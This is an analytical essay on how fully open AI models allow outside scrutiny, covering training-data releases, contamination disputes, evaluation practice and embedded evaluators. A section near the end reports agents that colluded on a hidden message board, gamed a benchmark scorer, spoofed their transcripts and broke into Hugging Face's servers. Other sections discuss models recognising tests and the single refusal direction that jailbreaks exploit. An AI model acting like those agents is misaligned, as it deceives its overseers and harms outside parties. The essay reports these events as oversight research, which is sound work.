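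Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, using mostly public money. In September 2025 they released models with 8 and 70 billion weights, along with checkpoints, training code and data preparation scripts. In the subtitle of *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) promise "open and compliant" models for many languages. Compliance meant respecting copyright and data protection law, and two of the project's advisers came from the law firm Vischer.

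K2 Horizon is a set of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, launched it on 3 September 2026. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, said he wanted to show regulators that open models can perform competitively, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. National prestige was another motive. MBZUAI (2026) said the release "cements the UAE's leadership" in building advanced AI with national institutions. MBZUAI did not include a budget in its launch statement.

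MBZUAI also said prematurely that every model came with its training data. KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026), a German check from the next day, found that the two main data sets linked from the download pages were not accessible. The page for the smaller 7B model listed the data and code as public, while the page for the largest model said they "will be released".

By November IFM had delivered most of what it promised. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. Some of the data is still missing from the release:

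- IFM does not redistribute the public data sets it took from other developers, which offered it about 9.4 trillion tokens to choose from. Outsiders have to collect these from their original publishers.
- It does not redistribute its multilingual text, which makes up about 7% of the mixture.
- For the later stages of training, IFM published the programs that generate the data instead of the data. Language models write much of this text, so running the programs again would produce similar documents but not the same ones.

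The last gap matters because the models learned much of their agentic behaviour in those later stages. An outsider who notices something strange in that behaviour can study how IFM made the training examples but can't search them.

### Random rewards and Qwen's maths scores

A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and a dispute that began in 2025 shows how hard it is to rule out without access to that data.

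The dispute concerns reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. In maths training, a program normally rewards answers that match the correct one. Researchers instead assigned rewards by coin toss, so wrong answers were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, reports that this raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

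The result is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. In simplified form, the average push on the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = 0$$

where $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives it, $r$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The coin does not depend on the answer, so training encourages and discourages each kind of answer equally often.

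*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. One concerns clipping, which limits how much a single round of training can change a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random training could therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. One of Qwen's habits was to reason in the style of computer code, which may have helped it solve problems.

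Another explanation is contamination. Researchers gave the models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. If Qwen had memorised the problems and their answers, training with random rewards might have made it recall them more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

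*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tried to avoid the problem by using a program to generate new arithmetic questions that no model can have seen. Only correct rewards produced stable gains on these questions. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 came out. Both results support contamination as the explanation, but neither set of questions is quite like MATH-500, so a useful habit might also have helped less on them.

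The third explanation is that stronger models benefit from random rewards and weaker ones don't. Its supporters calculate that clipping's effect is too small to explain the gains, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

Researchers could run the completion test because Qwen's weights were public throughout. But Alibaba has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can count how often each problem appeared in it or check whether the answers appeared too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) had to compare its own data with the sources Alibaba listed, and could state only a belief that the two do not overlap.

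With OLMo 2, a researcher can search the training data for all 500 problems and use the checkpoints to test the same model at different stages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards from two starting points and found that the model changed more from one than from the other, even when the answers and rewards were identical. It also replaced the maths questions with random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem above the tokens greatly changed the accuracy after training, as it did with Qwen and Llama. The response to random rewards therefore depends on the model's state and the prompt, not just on which company made the model.

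A more decisive experiment would train two copies of one OLMo checkpoint, one on text that includes MATH-500 and the other on the same text without it, and then train both with random rewards. If only the contaminated copy improved, contamination would be enough to produce the effect. Researchers would still need Alibaba's training data to show that this happened in Qwen.

A model whose training data is public may still have been trained on benchmark questions. IFM compared its training data with 208 benchmarks, looking for matching runs of eight tokens, and removed contaminated documents for the 18 benchmarks whose results it reports. By the time of its main count, it had removed 88,625 documents, most of them because they matched MMLU or MMLU-Pro, two general knowledge tests. IFM admits that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders can try a better method on the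 data IFM has published, which they can't do for Qwen.

### Seeing when a behaviour appeared

Most developers who publish a model's weights publish only those from the end of training. Researchers who wanted to study how GPT-2 changed during training could not get its intermediate checkpoints from OpenAI, so a Stanford team trained ten new versions of its two smaller sizes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studies those versions alongside OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

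Partway through a later stage of training, the scores of K2 Horizon's 3.7B model fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint that IFM tested, so the final weights alone would not have shown the drop. The model's prediction error, which developers normally watch for signs of trouble, did not jump at the same time. IFM does not explain the drop, but outsiders can compare the checkpoints from before and after it.

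The training data can also explain a model's odd habits. When IFM used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. IFM removed the phrase before training. If the phrase had stayed in and K2 Horizon had started repeating it, anyone with the data could have found a likely cause in minutes.

### OLMoTrace

Ai2 made that kind of search available to people who don't have terabytes of storage. Its tool OLMoTrace, introduced in 2025, lets a user ask an OLMo model a question and then see which parts of the answer also appear in the training data. It works roughly as follows:

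1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which contain rarer words, and discards stock phrases.
3. It retrieves documents containing them and puts those closest in subject to the conversation first.

The search covers trillions of tokens in only seconds because Ai2 sorts the text into an index beforehand, like the words in a dictionary.

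A match does not prove that the document caused the answer. Suppose OLMo generates the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall", and OLMoTrace finds it on a travel blog. The model may have learned the height from hundreds of other pages, some in French, and might have produced the same sentence without the blog. To test the blog's influence, researchers would have to train a copy of the model without it, or at least compare checkpoints from before and after training on it. The match also does not show that the sentence is true, since the blog may be wrong.

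The tool also misses text that the model has reworded, so finding no match doesn't mean that the model made something up.

Synthetic data weakens this kind of tracing further. About 10 trillion tokens of K2 Horizon's training text came from language models, largely Qwen3 and gpt-oss. An outsider who traces a claim to one of these documents may learn only that gpt-oss wrote it. Finding out where gpt-oss got it would require OpenAI's training data, which is private. IFM also left most of this text unchecked, arguing that a wrong solution still contains thousands of useful tokens and that strict checking would make the data less varied. Readers can examine the mistakes and judge whether that decision was sensible.

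### Checking promises about copyright and privacy

The Apertus team said it had honoured website owners' requests to keep AI crawlers away, even for pages collected before the owner made the request. A newspaper that opted out could check this by rebuilding the relevant data with the team's scripts and searching for its articles. With a typical open-weight model, it could only try to get the model to reproduce them, and failing to do so would be weak evidence that they weren't in the training data.

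The team also tried to stop Apertus from memorising passages. The training software leaves a small share of tokens out of its error calculation, so the model never learns to predict them and its output tends to depart from the original when it reproduces a passage. Outsiders can test this by giving Apertus the start of a known training document and comparing its continuation with the original. Carlini and colleagues had to send their suspected GPT-2 passages to OpenAI for that comparison. Florian Tramèr, one of those colleagues, later advised the Apertus project.

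With open data, it is easier to prove that a developer broke a promise than that it kept one. An outsider who finds a private phone number in the data has proved that a filter failed, but one who finds none may have searched for the wrong thing. Outsiders also have to trust that the model was trained on the published data. Few could check by repeating the training, since pre-training K2 Horizon's largest model took roughly $2\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations by the usual $6ND$ estimate.

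### How capable the fully open models are

Fully open models have generally been weaker than the best open-weight ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32B base model beat the much larger Apertus 70B and came within a few points of strong open-weight models in maths and code. The smaller OLMo 3 7B was further behind, scoring 54.6 in maths and 30.9 in code in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), compared with 67.2 and 46.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Alibaba trained the Qwen model with nearly seven times as much computing power, which probably explains much of the difference.

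K2 Horizon narrowed the gap. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* compares the largest model with GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5:

| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (Toolathlon Verified) | 65.3% | 59.9% | 71.6% |
| Working in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
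| Physics research problems (CritPt) | 8.6% | 20.9% | 16.9% |

IFM produced the K2 Horizon scores and some of its rivals' scores, and KIberblick found no independent tests at the launch. The rivals in the comparison were also not the newest models, since Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 nine days earlier and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on the same day as K2 Horizon. An attacker looking for a capable model therefore already had better choices, and releasing K2 Horizon's weights probably added little risk of misuse.

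Most people will keep using models that outsiders can inspect less thoroughly. Research on fully open models can still help these users when it concerns how training works in general. For example, researchers could test CrowdStrike's guess that political training made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure by training two copies of OLMo, one with similar political examples and one without, and comparing the security of the code they write. That would show whether the explanation is plausible, but not what DeepSeek did. Answering questions about a particular product, such as whether its developer used a certain newspaper's articles, requires that product's data.

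### Why developers withhold training data

Copyright is probably the strongest reason for keeping training data secret. A company that publishes its data gives writers and publishers a list of works to sue over. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books it had downloaded. Fear of such claims explains the secrecy but does not justify it, because writers cannot enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work. Some developers have a better excuse, because a licence can let them train on a text but not republish it. IFM says it used other developers' data sets under their original licences and does not pass them on. It still names them and describes which parts it used.

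Publishing the data also raises a reasonable privacy concern, because web text contains names, addresses and embarrassing old posts that are easier to find in a tidy collection. Like weights, the collection stays in circulation once people have copied it. But the model may reveal the same details, as GPT-2 did, so a developer worried about privacy should remove them before training whether or not it publishes the data. Filters will miss some, and publication makes those failures more harmful but also easier for outsiders to report.

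The same is true of dangerous or illegal material. In 2023 Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, an open data set used to train Stable Diffusion. Publishing the links had helped to spread the images, but it also let outsiders discover them. LAION withdrew the data and later issued a cleaned version. A developer can filter out documents that would help someone make biological weapons and publish only the rest, so that others can check the filter without receiving a ready-made collection for fine-tuning.

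Competition may matter as much as any of these. IFM reports that its largest gains came from new and varied data, so a company that publishes its data helps rivals copy a main source of its model's quality. That is less of a problem for IFM and Ai2 than for a company that depends on selling its models. But a developer that keeps its data secret can still answer narrow questions about it. OpenAI did this for Carlini and colleagues, and Alibaba could report how many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data without publishing the data itself.

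## How much outside testing open models receive

DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.3 attracted government testers, security companies and university researchers because they were famous and politically sensitive. Most open-weight models are neither. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, far more than anyone could examine closely. Tse and colleagues list a "broader evaluator pool" as a benefit of publishing weights, since regulators, charities and university researchers can then test a model without asking its developer. Several counts of tests and papers partly show whether they do.

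### Tests designed for open weights

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models (sets of related models, usually in several sizes) released between January 2025 and April 2026. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the American research institute RAND, they argue that existing practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. They proposed "proportional evaluation" approaches to address those risks and checked the 37 families against four of these approaches. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

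Ordinary refusal tests illustrate the mismatch, which is why OpenAI added a worst-case fine-tuning test for gpt-oss. A model family that met none of the four criteria may still have undergone many ordinary tests, and outsiders may have studied it after release.

An earlier survey by Casper and colleagues points the same way. They took the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading organisations and read what the developers had written about five kinds of safeguard:

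- filtering the training data for safety;
- training the model to resist tampering, which means fine-tuning or any other change to the weights;
- testing a version that someone has tampered with;
- releasing the model in stages;
- tracing where copies and modified versions came from.

Six of the ten developers mentioned filtering, some in three sentences or fewer. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and no developer mentioned any of the other three safeguards. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five, but a year later the company helped write a framework that calls worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary.

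Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. Stephen Casper also worked on the RAND review, so the two sources are not fully independent, but readers can check the earlier survey by reading the ten reports.

### What researchers do with the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines published work by people who download models, a group both of those reviews cover less than testing and safeguards. The report, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, it reviews up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract, for a total of 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, including a few duplicates. In 258 of them, the researchers had used a model in a way that required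 its weights.

That doesn't mean 46% of research on open models needs weights, because many of the other papers only mentioned a model, for instance to compare its score with another's. CSET also set aside papers that only involved prompting an open model, since researchers could have done the same with a closed one.

CSET sorted the 258 papers by what the researchers did. Many papers appear in more than one row.

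| Use | What the researchers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further for a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studied its weights, activations or other internals | 27% |
| Compression | Shrank it to run on cheaper hardware | 27% |
| Modification | Changed it in other ways, such as making it faster | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Expanded its general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% |
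| Combination | Merged it, or parts of it, with other models | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measured how it ran on different machines | 1% |

Examination, the use closest to scrutiny, appears in about 70 papers, and in most of CSET's examples the researchers used a convenient model to study how language models work in general. Fine-tuning was much more common, appearing in 174 papers. In 149 of those, researchers trained a model on new data, for example to teach it chemistry or Chinese vocabulary. So most researchers in this sample used the weights to build something or develop a technique, and relatively few set out to check on a developer.

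Some of the work did improve safety. Researchers in Singapore edited several layers (the successive stages in which a model processes text) that they had found to be critical to safe behaviour in Llama 2 and Mistral. The edited models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and still handled harmless questions well.

Research on closed models was much less varied. CSET found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them relied on prompting. It found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, but only by searching for them specifically. Even prompting can be limited when the developer controls the model. One group that tested ChatGPT's mathematics through the website had no official information about which version it was using and could not change the setting that controls how random the answers are. A researcher with the weights would know the version and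 could choose the setting.

The study shows that weights let researchers ask more kinds of questions. It cannot show how many open models go unexamined, because CSET started from highly cited papers about popular models. The sample also ends before R1 and gpt-oss were released, so it misses the research they prompted.

### Whether open developers disclose more

A developer could partly make up for a lack of outside tests by reporting more about its own work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies that publish weights scored above average as a group, so publishing weights is somewhat associated with disclosing more about other things.

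Publishing weights is only loosely connected to scoring well. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, had the highest score, 95. xAI, which has published the weights of two versions of Grok, tied for the lowest score, 14, with Midjourney, whose image generator is closed.

Companies that mainly serve other businesses also scored above average, as did those that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. IBM sells mainly to businesses, so its customers may have influenced its score more than its attitude to releasing weights did. A bank that wants to build on IBM's Granite models, unlike most people who chat with Grok on X, has lawyers who ask where the training data came from.

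Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models after release. Publishing the weights reveals little about the data or computing power, and it makes usage harder to report. Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but many gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and few involved outsiders.

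### What open weights revealed about refusals

Some of the most useful research on open models is about weaknesses that closed models probably share. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, says that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly.

A model's activations correspond to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in this space. Roughly, the model declines when the point lies far enough in that direction and otherwise answers. The result was discouraging because it suggested that refusal has something close to a single point of failure. If a model recognised harmful requests in many separate ways, the others would still work when one failed.

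Qi and colleagues found a related weakness in refusal training. It mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so the model learns how to begin a refusal but much less about how to stop halfway through a harmful answer. Developers may be able to fix this by training the model on examples in which it does stop.

Outsiders can't look for the same direction inside GPT-5 or Claude, but closed models receive similar refusal training, so their refusals are probably not much deeper. Some direct evidence comes from 2023, when Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that defeat refusals, and some of these strings also worked on closed chatbots. Developers of closed models therefore have a good reason to run separate filters on their servers.

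The same research also helps people who want to remove an open model's refusals.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Access to weights has also helped researchers study a problem that affects tests of both open and closed models. A model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, in which case nobody could fully trust the results.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two kinds of prompt. Some resembled ordinary use, and others contained hints of a test. The researchers recorded the model's activations as it read each prompt, then trained a linear probe to guess from the activations which kind it had read. In its usual form, a linear probe is a very simple formula:

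$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list with one multiplier for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt was a test. Training the probe finds values of $w$ and $b$ that give good estimates. If such a simple formula succeeds, the activations must contain the information in a fairly plain form.

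The researchers tried this on models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and gpt-oss families. They found that awareness of being tested grew with the size of the model according to a power law,

$$A \approx c\,N^{k}$$

where $A$ is the measured awareness, $N$ is the number of weights, and $c$ and $k$ are constants estimated from the data. Doubling the size of a model therefore multiplies $A$ by the same factor, $2^k$, whatever size it was before. The researchers think this makes it possible to forecast awareness in larger models.

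Such a forecast has only indirect support for large closed models, the obvious place to apply it. Their developers may have trained them differently, and the trend must eventually flatten because a probe's accuracy can't exceed 100%. A successful probe also doesn't show that the information affects the model's behavior, since the probe may only have detected wording typical of test questions. Still, a company could run the same experiment on its closed model and publish the result, and outsiders now have a specific reason to ask for this.

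### What keeps people from looking

The best open models are expensive to run. Most of the models in CSET's study had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights and could run on one GPU or a small group of them, whereas Kimi K3 needs about twenty GPUs. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and infer that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. By the same reasoning, most scrutiny has to come from well-resourced testers, which rules out many university laboratories and charities.

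Thorough testing also takes more work than attacking. An attacker needs one modification that works, but a tester who wants to say how dangerous a model could become has to try many. Casper and colleagues explain that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length, training method and learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. Testing five options for each of these four would take $5^4 = 625$ training runs, without covering any other kind of tampering. Researchers don't yet know which runs they could safely skip. They also report a model's resistance to tampering in different units, such as tokens, training steps or computing power, which makes it hard to compare results between teams.

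Outside testing depends on people wanting to do it, and academic careers mostly reward new methods. CSET cites a Stanford paper that used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model using fewer resources, and has more than 4,000 citations. A careful report on whether one model reproduces phone numbers is useful until the next version comes out, and will probably get very few citations. Companies have weak incentives too. Casper and colleagues note that research on safeguards for open models is a risky investment with limited reward, since enough fine-tuning can undo any of them. Some developers pay for reports of flaws, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss contest, but someone who tests a model uninvited has to find funding elsewhere.

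Outside testers also face legal risks. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take action against people who test its model in good faith. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer one, and some put legal or technical obstacles in the way of safety tests. Suppose a licence forbids using the model to write malicious software. A researcher who asks for some to test whether the model refuses has arguably broken the licence. The developer might threaten to sue, and a doctoral student facing that risk is likely to test a different model.

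New models also arrive faster than outsiders can examine them. Casper said in a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a powerful new open model had appeared every few weeks since R1. CrowdStrike's findings about the code R1 writes came ten months after the model's release.

Modified versions add to the backlog of models to test. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A good test result for the original model is therefore weak evidence about a version that a hospital or a software company has adapted. Bad results are more likely to carry over, because any version built on the original can inherit its flaws.

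Governments have the money and legal standing to test open models that no one else tests, and CAISI has tested several after release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued in August that the US government should also stop exempting open models from its voluntary pre-release review.

### Inkling: testers invited before release

A developer can remove some of these obstacles by inviting testers in early, when their findings can still affect the release. Thinking Machines did this in 2026 with Inkling, which it published along with a smaller model, Inkling-Small. Four organisations had early access, and each covered a different area:

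- Scale AI looked for general misuse, using the company's written rules for the model's behaviour as its standard.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

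The choice of areas was sensible. Handshake AI tested the area that the families suing over GPT-4o would most have wanted examined, and Apollo's area includes the problem that the linear probes detected. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where the testers examined safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

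Thinking Machines carried out the fine-tuning study itself. It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open models give. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss by also training it to be better at biology and hacking, so the Inkling study is probably weaker evidence of what a determined team could achieve.

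It would also have been better to have outsiders attempt the fine-tuning, because people who build a safeguard may not try as hard, or as imaginatively, to break it. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of methods for making models resist tampering often reported that their models had withstood thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attacked such models, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

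Thinking Machines' post summarises the work of all four organisations in one sentence, without giving scores or listing the testers' recommendations. OpenAI's outside review of gpt-oss is better documented because one of the reviewers, METR, published its own account. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations. After reading the final paper, METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent.

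## Inspecting a model without publishing its weights

The four organisations that tested Inkling did so before anyone else could download it. Thinking Machines could have given them the same access and then kept the weights private. If outsiders can examine a closed model as thoroughly as an open one, scrutiny is a weak reason for an irreversible release, and the developer would need another, such as wanting people to build on the model.

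### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access between a chat window and a copy of the weights. The table below follows that scheme but gives fine-tuning its own row, because a developer can offer it separately.

| Access | How a developer could provide it | What testers can do |
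|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An ordinary account or programming interface | Ask test questions, write jailbreaks by hand, try attacks that worked on other models |
| Grey-box | A researcher's interface that also shows some internals, such as the probability of each possible next token | Use those probabilities to guide an attack |
| Fine-tuning | A service that trains the model on the tester's examples but keeps the weights | Look for dangerous abilities that refusal training hides |
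| De facto white-box | An interface or a secure room in which testers run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it | Read and change activations, calculate attacks from the weights |
| White-box | A copy of the weights | All of the above, on the tester's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Check how the developer made the model, and aim tests at likely weak points |

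Of the 15 techniques that Casper and colleagues compare, copying the weights is the only one that full white-box access permits and de facto white-box access does not. So Goodfire could have done much the same work on a closed model as it did on R1 if the developer had given it de facto access.

The paper argues against relying on black-box tests, first because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Testers have to guess which ones matter, as CrowdStrike did with its 121 wordings, and can easily miss a rare failure. With access to the weights, a tester can calculate which small change to a prompt would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, make that change, and repeat. Black-box testers also cannot separate a model from the filters around it, which is why testers needed a downloaded copy of R1 to show where the censorship came from. And a developer that knows the test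 questions can correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine*, mathbabe (2024), whose company does such audits, dismissed the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. Black-box access does seem to be enough for some audits. For example, an auditor can compare a hiring tool's outputs to see whether it rates women lower than equally qualified men. Black-box access is much less adequate for finding out what a model could do after somebody removes its refusals.

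Engineers have found ways to keep test questions from leaking. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on a set-up in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute, so this protection need not be slow.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

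In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

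In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had created, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

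On its first two visits, METR's team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The team had already seen some of these, which OpenAI chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

METR reconstructed the attack roughly as follows:

1. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in Artifactory, a system from which OpenAI's agents installed software. It created directories there whose names served as messages. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours.
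2. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not actually set up that check, so the cheat would have worked.
3. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.
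4. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part.

METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. The correction matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the main motive.

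The investigators also found that some of their evidence was false. At least 96 transcripts showed an agent running one command when it had run another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

METR could not check many things. An internal OpenAI model ran about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the investigators could not question it or run it again. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. The agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message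 board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks they probably didn't alter the messages.

The agreement caused other gaps by limiting the investigation to seven questions. It excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced such behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. METR also could not investigate agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, or the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

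Someone who downloaded the model's weights would not have had the messages and transcripts that METR used, because weights contain no log of what a model has done. Without those records, they could not have learned that OpenAI had left out the check the agents were trying to defeat. The weights were also unlikely to be published, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that was never intended for release.

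The weights would have helped answer some of the excluded questions. Researchers could have rerun the agents with solvable tasks, or without a message board, to see whether they still attacked anyone. But they could have done this on OpenAI's premises, without giving the public a model that had just helped break into a company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but that the accord is voluntary.

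Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and the internal tools that its own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

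METR was then the only organisation with this much access. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet.

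OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
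- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These are serious organisations, and they have access to unreleased models and training data, but they have much less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may still report the refusal.

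### Safe harbours and tiered release

Safe harbours help good-faith testers who, unlike embedded evaluators, have no invitation from the developer. For a closed model, the developer has to promise not to close these testers' accounts as well as not to sue them, because it could otherwise cut them off halfway through an experiment. It also has to define good faith, for example by requiring testers to leave other customers' data alone and to give it time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish. Even a generous safe harbour protects only the access testers already have, which for most is black-box.

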